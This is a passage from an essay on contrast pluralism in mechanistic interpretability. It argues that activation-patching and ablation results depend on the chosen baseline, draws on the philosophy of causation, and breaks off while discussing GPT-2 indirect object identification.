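# Contrast pluralism about the causal roles of neural network components

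## Components, interventions and baselines

Mechanistic interpretability studies a neural network's internal parts to find out how the network produces its outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a programmer turning a compiled program back into readable source code. In the field's standard experiment, an *intervention*, a researcher replaces the activity of one part with some other value, lets the rest of the network compute as usual, and observes the output. The result depends on the replacement value, called the *baseline*, and researchers have several baselines to choose from.

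Contrast pluralism is the view that this dependence is not a defect. On this view, an experiment of this kind shows the effect of a part's actual activity compared with that of one particular replacement, and several replacements are equally legitimate. No school goes by this name, which groups ideas that different authors have proposed separately, and accepting one of them does not commit anyone to the rest.

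### The parts of a transformer

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage and colleagues describe the vectors passing through the stack as a *residual stream*. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream at a given token is the sum of the original token vector and the results of all earlier layers. At the end, the network converts the stream at the last token into a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

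Two kinds of component write to the stream. An attention layer consists of several *attention heads* that run in parallel, and each head copies information from the stream at one token to the stream at another. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) *layer* that follows transforms the stream at each token separately. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the model has to predict "Rome" at the word "in", which carries no information about Rome on its own. Some head must therefore copy information about the Colosseum to that token.

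A *component* is any part of a model that a researcher can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP layer, or the whole stream at one token after a given layer. Its *activation* is the vector it outputs on a particular input. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) defines a *circuit* in its glossary as the path through a model's components that computes some behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the term more loosely for a collection of components responsible for a behaviour, and add that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest one. Researchers usually identify a circuit through a long series of interventions, so any doubt about one of those interventions is also a doubt about the circuit.

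### Patching the Colosseum

*Activation patching* replaces a component's activation with the one the same component produces on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with the example of finding which components are responsible when a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

1. Choose a second prompt that resembles the first but elicits a different answer, such as "The Louvre is in".
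2. Choose which components to test, say the MLP layers.
3. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save their activations.
4. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one MLP layer's output with the saved one, and let the later layers carry on from there.
5. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those of the untouched run. The patched output typically lands somewhere between the two answers.
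6. Repeat for every MLP layer.

A layer that pushes the answer towards "Paris" carries something that differs between the Louvre prompt and the Colosseum prompt, but it need not carry anything else that the model uses to answer. The Colosseum prompt is in English, concerns a certain landmark and asks for a location, and patching gives a different map of the same network depending on which of these features differs between the two prompts. If the saved activations come from the Louvre prompt, patching locates the handling of the landmark. If they come from "Il Colosseo è dentro", patching locates where the model stores the language of the prompt, and may not locate the components that recall the landmark's location, since the model needs them equally for both prompts. If one prompt asks for the Colosseum's city and the other for its country, patching locates whatever determines which attribute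 of the landmark the model retrieves.

Heimersheim and Nanda report no measurements for this example, but Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) ran similar experiments in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*. They took the residual stream at the last token of an English prompt and inserted it, one layer at a time, into a run on another prompt. If the source prompt is "The capital of France is" and the destination prompt is "The language spoken in Germany is", the answer "Berlin" shows that the patch transferred the request for a capital but not France. Patches at middle layers gave answers of this kind, and later patches gave the equivalent of "Paris". They also used prompts that differed in language to find where the language is acquired. In XGLM and EuroLLM, which have a single stack of layers, the last token acquired the relation (what the prompt asks about its subject),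 then the language, then the answer. In mT5, where a separate encoder reads the prompt first, relation and language appeared at about the same depth.

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, measured the gap in four other models. Patches that changed only the relation took effect 10 to 16 layers before patches that changed only the entity, such as the country. As a control in the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, Agarwal patched the last token's stream at layer 14 from prompts like "The official language of Japan is" into prompts like "The capital of France is". The model answered as if asked for the language of France in 82 per cent of trials, and gave the source prompt's own answer, "Japanese", in 4 per cent. So at that layer the component controls the answer where the prompts differ in relation, but hardly at all where they differ in country. The country was present at its own token, where patching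 in early layers switched the answer 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

The order of arrival is not fixed in language models either. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) patched activations from a German-to-Italian translation prompt for "book" into a French-to-Chinese one for "lemon". Llama 2 7B produced "lemon" in Chinese for patches up to layer 11, "lemon" in Italian for layers 12 to 16, and "book" in Italian after that. The output language came before the concept, presumably because a translation prompt specifies the language.

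### The baseline as an argument of the formula

Causal mediation analysis, the study of how causes work through intermediate steps, supplies a formula for what such experiments measure. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, build their survey of the field on it. In slightly different notation, the effect of component *c* on input *x* relative to baseline *a′* is

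m(M(x)) − m(M(x | do(c = a′)))

*M* is the network and *M(x)* is its output on *x*. The measure *m* turns that output into one number, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The expression *do(c = a′)* means that the researcher overrides the value of component *c* with *a′*, and everything downstream is computed from the new value. A positive effect means the replacement lowered *m*.

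In an invented example, the logit of "Rome" exceeds that of "Paris" by 5 on the Colosseum prompt. If a researcher overwrites one head's activation with its activation from the Louvre prompt, the difference drops to −1, an effect of 6. With the activation from the Italian prompt, the difference stays at 5, and the effect is 0. With zeros, it falls to 3, and the effect is 2. These results do not conflict, because the formula depends on *a′* as well as on *x* and *c*, and *a′* was different each time. The pair of actual activation and baseline is the *contrast*. The effect of this head on this input has no definite value until a baseline is specified.

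The result of an intervention also depends on the input. Researchers call the input that produces the behaviour the *clean prompt*, and an altered input that does not the *corrupted prompt*. One can insert a corrupted activation into the clean run and see whether the behaviour breaks, or restore a clean activation in the corrupted run and see whether the behaviour returns, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) do in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can give different results. The circuit outputs 1 only if components A and B are both 1, as they are on the clean prompt. Both are 0 on the corrupted prompt. Setting A to 0 in the clean run changes the output from 1 to 0, but setting A to 1 in the corrupted run changes nothing, because B is still 0. Both tests switch the same component between the same two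 values, but only the first changes the output.

The *response function* gives the result of setting a component to each value *a′* it could take, with the input held fixed. Each contrast samples two points of this function, which can be too few. After a researcher knocks out a head, for example, later components often shift to partly compensate. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a single deletion cannot distinguish a later component that switches on in response from one that reacts in proportion to the change in its input, because one point is consistent with both.

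*Ablation* is an intervention meant to remove a component's contribution, and it has three common baselines. *Zero ablation* replaces the activation with zeros. *Mean ablation* replaces it with its average over a dataset. *Resample ablation* replaces it with its value on another input, which may be a random one or a matched corrupted prompt.

Each baseline has a drawback. A component's usual activation may be far from zero, so setting it to zero may not amount to removing the component and may give later layers inputs unlike any in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model", though its main experiments use zero ablation, with a mean-ablation rerun as a check. A mean activation may match no activation the network ever produces. A resampled activation is one the network does produce, but it carries information about a different input.

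The choice of baseline also affects which components are identified. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with subject–verb agreement. Swapping activations between "The key" and "The keys" isolates components that respond to grammatical number but misses others that the task needs. Ablation with a constant identifies more components, and may include a neuron that merely detects the word "dog", because removing it makes "is" less likely when the subject is a dog.

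### Three claims and a rival

These facts show that measured effects vary with the baseline, but they do not support contrast pluralism, which makes two stronger claims. The first is that a statement about a component's role is incomplete without a contrast. The second, stronger still, is that no contrast is privileged. Testing these claims requires particular cases.

Variation in results across contrasts, by comparison, is a well-supported empirical finding. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored clean MLP activations in corrupted runs, five neighbouring layers at a time. They corrupted the subject in two ways, by adding random noise to its token vectors and by swapping it for a similar subject, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. A restoring experiment compares clean activations with corrupted ones, so the two kinds of corruption set up different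 contrasts. With noise, a clear peak appeared around layer 16, the kind of result that had led earlier researchers to locate factual recall in the early and middle MLP layers. With swapped subjects, the peak was barely visible. Noise gave peaks two to five times higher however many layers they restored together. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, however, swapping gave the sharper picture. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the output measure and the reference distribution among the choices that affect results and are often left implicit.

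Disagreement between methods does not show that roles are relative to contrasts, since one method may be faulty, just as two thermometers may disagree because one is broken. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise is faulty in this way, because it gives the network inputs unlike those it normally handles and so disrupts the mechanisms under study. They recommend swapping instead.

The claim of incompleteness is that, even with sound instruments, "this head supplies the landmark's location" is unfinished until someone specifies "rather than what". Philosophers of causation have their own reasons for requiring this contrast, which the example of a medicine at different doses illustrates. The requirement is trivially right for effects, because the formula has no value without *a′*, but it is harder to establish for roles. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic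 of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance, which an intervention establishes when changing a component changes the behaviour, from causal role, the operation the component performs. One measured effect may fit several operations. They also hold that every mechanistic inference depends on how the researcher measured, but this concerns the evidence, and a component could still have a role that does not depend on the measurement. Someone could therefore accept that each effect needs a contrast and still think of the role as the single operation that explains all the effects.

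Even if a component has a causal role only relative to a baseline, some baselines may be better than others. The *privileged-baseline view* holds that one baseline gives a component's real causal role, much as heights are measured from sea level, but on better grounds than convention. Li and Janson (2024) give the best argument for this view in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Replacing an activation deletes what the component conveyed about the input, but it may also insert false information that misleads later layers. To find what the component contributes, we want to measure only the deletion, so baselines that insert less false information are better, and the best one comes closest to measuring the contribution. Li and Janson propose the constant that harms the model's performance least, and they call it the "unique" answer to the question of how well the model could have done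 without the component. On this view, we should expect results to vary across baselines, because poor baselines add different amounts of damage.

Pluralists can agree that some baselines are bad. They can count only *admissible contrasts*, those whose baseline is a value the component could realistically take, so that the rest of the network still works normally. Zeros may well fail that test. But pluralists deny that only one baseline will pass. The Colosseum case is their natural example, since the Italian prompt, the Louvre prompt and the request for a country are all ordinary inputs, and each reveals a different part of the network.

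A defender of the privileged baseline can fairly reply that these are three questions, each of which may have its own right baseline. The dispute therefore depends on what happens when the question is fixed without specifying a baseline in its wording. If two admissible baselines then yield different roles for the same component, the defender needs a reason to prefer one of them. If every such disagreement results from a faulty intervention or an ambiguous question, pluralism amounts only to the claim that different questions have different answers.

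## A medicine at three doses and the case for stating a contrast

Philosophers of causation were debating baselines before anyone patched a transformer, and they often use a medicine as an example. Suppose that patients with a certain disease recover with probability 0.2 if they take nothing, 0.6 if they take a moderate dose and 0.9 if they take a high dose. The moderate dose raises the probability of recovery by 0.4 compared with nothing, but lowers it by 0.3 compared with the high dose. Both figures are correct, so "the moderate dose causes recovery" is incomplete in roughly the way that "Lyon is to the north" is.

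Most people will still want to say, without stating a contrast, that the moderate dose causes recovery, because taking nothing seems the obvious comparison. This is the privileged-baseline view applied to medicine. Defenders of contrasts have to explain why the obvious comparison isn't the correct one.

### The search for a neutral state

Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, borrows the medicine from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, with slightly different probabilities of recovery: 0.2 on a placebo, 0.4 on a moderate dose and 0.9 on a strong one. Hitchcock argues against the theory that an effect is more probable when its cause is present than when it is absent. A patient who does not get the moderate dose may get either a placebo or the strong dose. If the two are equally common, patients without the moderate dose recover with probability 0.55. That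 is more than 0.4, so the theory classes the moderate dose as preventing recovery. The lower middle figure matters because at 0.6 the theory would have classed the dose as a cause. The verdict also changes with the proportions, since even at 0.4 the moderate dose counts as a cause once placebo patients outnumber strong-dose patients by more than five to two. But whether a drug works should depend on its chemistry and on human physiology, not on what other patients receive.

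Resample ablation can have the same problem. When a researcher averages a component's effect over replacement activations from a dataset, the result depends on the dataset's mix of inputs, and a different mix may reverse its sign.

Humphreys's solution is to compare each supposed cause with a *neutral state*, an objectively determined alternative that may differ from one cause to another. For the medicine, the neutral state is the placebo rather than no treatment, since receiving a pill from a doctor can help whatever the pill contains. Hitchcock tests this solution on another case, the effect of a blood pressure of 180/120 on surviving the next year, and tries several candidates for the neutral state.

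- Zero blood pressure is the natural zero of the scale. But nobody survives it, so 180/120 comes out as promoting survival.
- The optimal level, say 120/80, gives the right answer for 180/120. But the optimal level compared with itself makes no difference, so having ideal blood pressure would be as irrelevant to survival as shoe size.
- The average level makes the effect of high blood pressure depend on demographics. It also comes close to making "the average fifty-year-old male has dangerously high blood pressure" false by definition.

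These candidates correspond rather closely to the baselines used for neural networks: zero ablation, the least harmful constant that Li and Janson recommend, and mean ablation. The second objection also applies. If a component produces the same useful vector on every input, that vector can serve as the constant, so the replacement does no harm and the component gets no credit. Li and Janson could accept this, since they want to measure what a component conveys about the input, and an unvarying vector conveys nothing. But someone who wanted to know whether the network needs the vector would get the wrong answer. Hitchcock's argument shows that the obvious recipes for finding a neutral state fail in at least one ordinary case. It does not prove that a neutral state never exists, but anyone who proposes another recipe has to show that it works.

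### From contrasts to the whole function

The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin offer another solution by adding a third place to the causal relation, for the alternative being compared. The moderate dose is then a positive cause of recovery relative to the placebo and a negative one relative to the strong dose, so we don't have to say which it is absolutely. In conversation we usually leave the alternative unstated and rely on the listener to supply it. Hitchcock points out that this does not make causation subjective, because context determines only which three-place claim a speaker is making, and whether that claim is true depends on the facts.

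Hitchcock prefers this solution to the other two but still finds it insufficient. Suppose the researchers also care about side effects, and patients survive without complications with probability 0.2 on the placebo, 0.3 on the moderate dose and 0.1 on the strong one. Taking the drug, at whatever dose, then promotes survival without complications if more than half of those who take it take the moderate dose, but not if fewer do. Stating the contrast does not help, because the placebo is the only alternative. The problem now is that the cause, taking the drug, combines two doses with opposite effects.

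Hitchcock proposes to let the whole function *f*(*x*) = P(recovery | dose = *x*) represent the drug's causal relevance. Words like "promotes" and "prevents" describe something about the shape of this function, usually by comparing two of its points. They do not sort causes into natural kinds, because the function can have any shape. One argument for this view comes from decision making. A doctor who knows *f*, the side effects and the price knows everything about the drug that bears on what to prescribe. On Humphreys's theory, the same doctor might still not know whether a moderate dose causes recovery, because she might not know which dose is neutral. That missing fact would make no difference to any decision about the drug, so it is strange to call it the drug's real effect.

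Hitchcock's reasoning both helps and hurts contrast pluralism. It removes the reason to look for one correct baseline, but it also describes the drug in a way that needs no baseline. Someone who accepts his picture could say that a component's causal role is its response function, which is complete without any contrasts, and that each patching experiment measures two points of it. Nobody can write down a function whose argument is a vector of thousands of numbers, but this limits only what researchers can report. Hitchcock also concedes that ordinary causal language is too coarse to describe *f* in full. Pluralists can better reply that the response function itself depends on background conditions. Hitchcock defines *f* with other factors held fixed, and a resistant strain of the disease may have a nearly flat curve where other strains have a steep one. A component likewise has a different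 response function for each input.

### Rather than what, and what rather than what

In the dose example, only the cause has a contrast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) traces this three-place view to Hitchcock's work on probabilistic causation, and a second three-place view, which puts the contrast on the effect, to Bas van Fraassen's work on explanation. For example, the right answer to "Why did Adam eat the apple?" depends on whether the alternative is throwing the apple away or eating a pear. Hitchcock (1996), in *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims*, set out to treat the two literatures together because they had developed almost separately.

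Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism* treats causation as a four-place relation in which *c* rather than *c\** causes *e* rather than *e\**. Roughly, the claim is true if *e\** would have happened had *c\** happened. Schaffer's example is a railway switch with three settings: "broken" derails the train, "local" sends it slowly to the station, and "express" sends it there fast. Someone sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive slowly. Setting it to local rather than broken caused them to arrive rather than derail. Setting it to local rather than express did not cause them to arrive rather than derail, since they would have arrived either way, but it did cause them to arrive slowly rather than swiftly. The switch moved once and the train arrived once, so the differences between these claims must come from the contrasts.

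The usual patching experiment already fills all four places. In the Colosseum example, the clean and corrupted activations form the first pair. The second pair is "Rome" rather than "Paris", which the researcher sets by measuring the difference between those two logits. This effect contrast is easy to overlook because it is part of the choice of the measure *m*. A component could leave the difference between "Rome" and "Paris" unchanged and still change the difference between "Rome" and "the", if its role were to make the model name a city of some kind.

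Schaffer wants the extra places to solve several puzzles. Forest rangers deny that oxygen caused a fire, while imaginary visitors from Venus would name oxygen first. The rangers, unlike the visitors, take oxygen for granted, so only the visitors treat its absence as an alternative. When a tense John McEnroe serves awkwardly, we accept that the tension caused him to serve awkwardly but deny that it caused him to serve. This is because "serve awkwardly" suggests the alternative "serve gracefully", while "serve" suggests "stand still".

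The puzzle about chains of causes has the clearest lesson for circuits. A dog bites off a terrorist's right forefinger, so the terrorist presses the detonator with the left one, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused the left-handed press and the press caused the explosion, yet the bite did not cause the explosion. According to Schaffer, the chain breaks because the middle contrast shifts. The bite caused the terrorist to press with the left finger rather than the right, while pressing with the left finger rather than walking away caused the explosion. Schaffer holds that the inference is valid if the middle contrast stays the same. Researchers assemble circuits from similar links, in which one head affects another and the second affects the output. If they established the first link by swapping in one set of activations and the second by swapping in another, it does not follow that the first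 head affects the output through the second. Showing that requires a separate experiment or the same contrast for both links.

Schaffer also gives a general reason for contrasts. We want causes to make a difference, give us a means of control and support explanations, and each of these notions already involves a contrast. On control, Schaffer quotes the philosopher James Woodward, who concludes that "all causal claims must be interpretable as having a contrastive structure". Changing a cause always means changing it into something in particular, and the effect may depend on what that is.

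### Interventions and serious possibilities

That remark comes from *Making Things Happen* (2003), the book in which Woodward develops interventionism. On this theory, one variable causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second, at least in some circumstances. Woodward defines an intervention more strictly than everyday usage does. An intervention on a patient's dose must determine the dose by itself, overriding whatever would otherwise have set it. It must also affect recovery only through the dose. A trial that compares pills with no pills violates this condition, because being handed a pill may help on its own, and a placebo is used to prevent this problem. Finally, the intervention must not be correlated with other things that affect recovery, as it would be if doctors gave the strong dose to their healthiest patients.

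Overwriting an activation satisfies these conditions almost by construction, because the new value does not depend on the earlier layers and affects the output only through the component. This is an advantage over medicine, and it explains why mechanistic interpretability can borrow the theory so directly. But any value would satisfy the conditions, so they do not determine which one to write.

Two further ideas of Woodward's limit the choice, and one is *invariance*. A generalisation can support causal claims if it continues to hold under some range of interventions, even if not all. A spring's stretch is proportional to the weight hanging from it until the weight is too great, and we don't conclude from this that the proportionality was never causal. A claim about a component could likewise come with a range, such as the activations that arise on ordinary text. If the claim then failed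 when the component's activations were set to zero, that would show where the range ends without refuting the claim.

The other idea is that only *serious possibilities* count as alternatives. Suppose that a gardener fails to water the flowers and they wilt. They would have survived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but we blame only the gardener. If every imaginable alternative counted, everyone's failure to water the flowers would be a cause of the wilting. Under this restriction, the gardener's watering counts as an alternative and the Queen's does not. This is also why an admissible contrast must use a value the component could realistically take.

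It is harder to say what makes a possibility serious. In *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, Montminy and Russo (2015) appeal to norms about what usually happens, how a device or organ is supposed to function, and what people owe each other. For example, the gardener, unlike the Queen, has a contract. Networks have no contracts, but statistical norms apply to them easily, and norms of function apply with some strain. These two kinds of norm may conflict, since an activation from rare inputs is statistically abnormal even if handling rare inputs is the component's whole function.

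### The range a population covers

Biologists had met the problem of range earlier, when they argued over how much of a trait is due to genes. Their standard tool was the analysis of variance, which splits the variation in a trait into a share associated with differences in genes and a share associated with differences in environment. In *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin objected that this split describes one population in the environments it happens to occupy and does not show how genes and environments produce the trait. The *norm of reaction* shows this by giving the trait that each genotype would develop in each environment.

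The medicine example shows why the objection is strong. Suppose half of all patients are type A, with recovery probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 at the three doses, and half are type B, for whom the high dose is toxic, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. A hospital that gives patients either nothing or the moderate dose will find that dose accounts for all the difference in recovery rates between groups. A hospital that gives everyone the high dose will find that type accounts for all of it. Both results are correct, but neither describes the drug. The dose-response curves for the two types do, and one can use them to work out what either hospital would find.

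Lewontin's argument is a reason not to summarise a component's importance by averaging over a dataset, since the average depends on both the component and the dataset. Like Hitchcock's argument, and for much the same reason, it supports using the whole response function instead. But a norm of reaction is also a function over some set of environments, and nobody has measured one over all possible environments. In practice, following Lewontin's advice means covering more of the range and reporting how much was covered.

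C. Kenneth Waters draws nearly the opposite moral in *Causes That Make a Difference* (2007). Many factors would change an outcome if altered, and if all of them are causes, singling out any one looks arbitrary. Waters distinguishes potential difference makers, which would change the outcome if they varied, from actual difference makers, which do vary in a given population and whose variation accounts at least in part for the variation in the outcome. In the laboratory fruit fly populations of early classical genetics, a difference in a single gene could account for a difference in eye colour, though a fly needs many other genes and suitable conditions to have coloured eyes at all. Once we specify the population, which factors are actual difference makers is a matter of fact and does not depend on the investigator's interests.

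Waters's distinction gives a principled reason to choose resampling over zeroing as the contrast when the question is about differences in behaviour. In a hospital where every patient gets the moderate dose, the dose is only a potential difference maker, however large the effect of changing it would be. The same is true of a component whose activation hardly varies over a set of prompts. Zeroing it may ruin the output, but it doesn't help explain why the model answers "Rome" to one prompt and "Paris" to another. Resampling, which swaps in activations from other prompts in the set, finds the actual difference makers.

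It does not give us a single baseline, though, because someone still has to choose the population. A component that registers the language of the prompt makes no actual difference among English prompts about different landmarks, but it may make most of the difference among prompts about one landmark in different languages. Lewontin and Waters agree on the facts of such a case but disagree on whether the variation that happens to occur deserves special standing. The answer seems to depend on whether one wants to explain observed behaviour or predict behaviour on new inputs.

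### Objections to contrastive causation

The causes so far have been kinds of thing, such as moderate doses or genes of a certain sort. Schaffer's theory also covers single events, such as one movement of one switch, and this part of it has met the strongest resistance. Steglich-Petersen (2016), in *A Reply to Céspedes' Defense of Causal Contrastivism*, restates an argument first published in 2012. On the contrastive account, "Susan's stealing the bicycle rather than buying it caused her arrest" is true if she would have avoided arrest by buying it, whether or not she would in fact have bought it. But suppose we add, "If she hadn't stolen the bicycle, she wouldn't have bought it but would have stolen the skis." Steglich-Petersen thinks this addition contradicts the original claim. If so, "A rather than A\* caused B" implies that A\* is what would have happened without A, so the facts determine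 the contrast and we cannot choose it freely.

Céspedes (2015), in *A Defense of the Contrastive Theory of Causation*, had already replied that the two sentences clash only for someone who already accepts that implication, so the argument assumes its conclusion. Céspedes also rejects the implication itself. Suppose Susan is a kleptomaniac with an urge to steal large objects. It may be false that stealing the bicycle in particular caused her arrest, since she would otherwise have stolen something else and been arrested for that. It is still true that stealing the bicycle rather than buying it caused her arrest. What she would have done instead may affect whether the contrastive claim is appropriate, but not whether it is true.

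Steglich-Petersen answers the first point well. We find the two sentences inconsistent as soon as we hear them, before we hold any principle about contrasts, and philosophers routinely rely on such judgements. Steglich-Petersen and Céspedes report different intuitions about the kleptomaniac, and Steglich-Petersen concedes that the argument depends on judgements Céspedes does not share.

The dispute over "rather than" matters less for a neural network than for Susan. A researcher who writes the Louvre activation into a head does not suppose that the head would have produced that activation if it had not produced its own. A trained network computes each activation from its input, so the head would have produced another value only if something earlier had been different, and many earlier things could have differed. Asking what the head would have produced instead, without saying what changed,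 is like asking what Susan would have done without saying what changed about her or the shop. Even if Steglich-Petersen is right about the words "rather than", the researcher can drop them and report that the answer flips when the Louvre activation replaces the head's own, and the measurements stay the same.

Montminy and Russo raise a different objection. They agree that causes make a difference and that differences need alternatives, but they deny that conversation selects the alternatives. On their account, one event causes another if at least one relevant alternative to the first would have led to something significantly different from the second. Circumstances and general norms determine which alternatives are relevant, regardless of who is talking. The complete removal of the cause is always relevant, and so is everything between the cause and its removal. If someone laces a cup of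 coffee with 10 milligrams of poison, the relevant alternatives include 9 milligrams, 8 milligrams and none.

On this account, if a patient took the moderate dose and recovered, and would not have recovered without it, the moderate dose caused the recovery. It doesn't matter that the high dose would also have worked, because one relevant alternative with a different outcome is enough. Likewise, if someone moved the railway switch from "broken" to "local", the move caused the passengers to arrive, and mentioning "express" doesn't change that. If "broken" was never a realistic setting, the move probably did not cause the arrival. The facts about the railway differ between these two cases, but "cause" means the same thing in both.

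Schaffer objects to the general strategy of treating unwelcome causal claims as true but pointless to mention, because pointless truths do not sound false. A man who keeps repeating that the earth is round seems mad, but nobody contradicts him. Forest rangers do contradict the claim that oxygen caused the fire, and adding "I don't mean to suggest that the lightning played no role" doesn't make the claim any more acceptable. Montminy and Russo answer that people often deny true sentences when they take them to mean more than they literally do. For example, we can properly say "Roger is not going to die" about a man with a scraped knee, although Roger is mortal. Montminy and Russo also suspect that the rangers would not object to calling oxygen *a* cause of the fire.

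Montminy and Russo also press a difficulty that Schaffer admits. If a king eats soup and dies, and we ask whether the soup killed him, we take both events for granted and have no alternative to either in mind, yet "the soup caused his death" can plainly be true. A contrastivist could say that when we have no more specific alternative in mind, the alternative is that the event did not happen. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, similarly reads "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not-P?". But Montminy and Russo point out that Schaffer cannot use this device, because he says that the rangers, who take oxygen for granted, have no alternative to oxygen available. Schaffer also concedes that linguistics offers no established mechanism by which a conversation could supply separate contrasts for the cause and the effect.

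The critics' account of what "cause" means, then, is at least as good as the contrastivists', but it is less helpful as a guide to experiments. It requires only one relevant alternative that changes the outcome, and almost any component of a network will have one. In the Colosseum example, substituting the Louvre activation may change the answer, while substituting the Italian one may not. On Montminy and Russo's account, the component is simply a cause, which leaves out what comparing the two results showed about *what* it contributes. Their rule that removal always counts as a relevant alternative doesn't give researchers a baseline either. It is clear what removing a poison would be, but it is unclear whether removing a head means replacing its output with zeros, its average, or something else, which was the original question.

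A third objection is that contrasts are sometimes helpful but may not accomplish much. Counterfactual theories define causes by what would have happened without them, and Reiss (2013), in *Contextualising Causation Part II*, discusses recent attempts to repair these theories by adding contrasts. In the slides of a talk on the same theme, *Contrastive Causation*, Reiss grants that contrasts help where our judgement is ambiguous, as it is over a stolen bicycle. Most problem cases aren't ambiguous. Reiss ate a full English breakfast and then gave a talk, and nobody thinks the breakfast caused the talk. But eating the breakfast rather than poisoned porridge did lead to the talk rather than no talk. To exclude contrasts like these, we need an account of which contrasts are admissible, and Reiss thinks only the context can supply one: the options people had, what they believed and wanted, what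 the person making the claim presupposes and which norms that person accepts. Once the theory includes all this, Reiss argues, the contrasts are redundant, because the context already determines the alternatives.

The first half of this seems right, and it is the philosophical form of the worry that circuit claims are empty if researchers can choose any contrast they like. Comparing an attention head's normal activation with a wildly abnormal one is like comparing breakfast with poisoned porridge. The head looks vital, but the researcher has only found that the network can be broken.

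The claim of redundancy is weaker. Under Reiss's theory, we still use the context to identify a pair of alternatives and then check what depends on what, so the result depends on the alternatives whether or not anyone mentions them. Speakers can leave the alternatives unstated because their listeners share the context, but readers of a paper about someone else's network often do not. If the paper states the baseline, they can evaluate the effect without reconstructing the intentions behind the experiment, although they still need the context to judge whether the baseline was sensible.

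### Kinds of behaviour and single runs

Most claims about components are general. When researchers say that a head copies information about a landmark to the end of the prompt, they mean that it does so over prompts of a certain kind, and they support the claim with averages over many such prompts. According to Céspedes, Steglich-Petersen's 2012 argument rejects contrasts only for single events and allows them for general causation and causal explanation, so it does not apply to these claims. Montminy and Russo likewise confine their theory to relations between particular events. Even the leading critics therefore leave open the part of contrast pluralism that matters most for circuits, the claim that a statement about a type of component behaviour is incomplete without a contrast.

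Other disputes do bear on general claims. Reiss's demand for an account of admissible contrasts applies to them in full, and so does the disagreement between Lewontin and Waters over the variation that actually occurs. Hitchcock's paper adds a dispute about what a general claim requires when the background varies. Ellery Eells counts something as a positive cause only if it raises the probability of the effect in every background context. Brian Skyrms asks only that it raise the probability in some contexts and lower it in none. A head that supports the right answer on nine prompts out of ten and opposes it on the tenth, with the same kind of baseline each time, fails both tests, though its average effect may be large and positive. Eells would call it a mixed cause.

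The disputes about single events matter when someone asks why a model gave a particular answer to a particular user. Here too the network is easier to study than Susan, because a researcher can rerun it on the same input with any alternative activation and see what follows. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, doubts that there is always an objective fact about whether one particular event caused another. Anyone who shares that doubt can still accept the result of every rerun, which shows what each alternative would have led to. The remaining disagreement is over whether one of those alternatives is privileged as the baseline for comparing the answer.

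## Attention heads found under one corrupted prompt and missed under another

Indirect object identification is a standard test case for methods of finding circuits. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", a language model should continue with "Mary". The subject, John, appears twice, so the model can solve the task by naming the person who appears only once, the indirect object Mary.

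Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small does this. The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates with random names, it preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes, four of which matter most here. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, and both counts start at zero.)

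- *Duplicate-token heads* act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write into the stream where the repeated name stood.
- *S-inhibition heads* (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) carry this information to the last token, where it steers later heads away from the subject.
- *Name movers* (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend from the last token to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- *Negative name movers* (10.7 and 11.10) attend to names in the same way but lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being overconfident.

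Some of the evidence for these roles involves no baseline. The name movers give the indirect object 59 per cent of their attention on average. Wang and colleagues also computed what a name mover would write if it attended fully to a given name, and that name was among the top five tokens over 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. *MURANO* (2026) repeats both measurements with similar results, and adds that they characterise a head's attention and its tendency to copy but do not show that the head copied the answer in any actual run; showing that requires an intervention.

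### Two ways to corrupt one sentence

As in their factual-recall experiments, Zhang and Nanda restored clean activations in corrupted runs, this time separately for each attention head of GPT-2 small. They averaged each head's effect over 500 sentences and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

In their main experiment they corrupted only the second "John". They either replaced it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, or added random noise to its token vector. In another experiment they left the second "John" alone and corrupted the other two names, by replacing them with random names or by adding noise to both. Measured by logit difference, with names replaced rather than noised, the two experiments detected these heads:

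| Class of head | Second "John" corrupted | First "John" and "Mary" corrupted |
|---|---|---|
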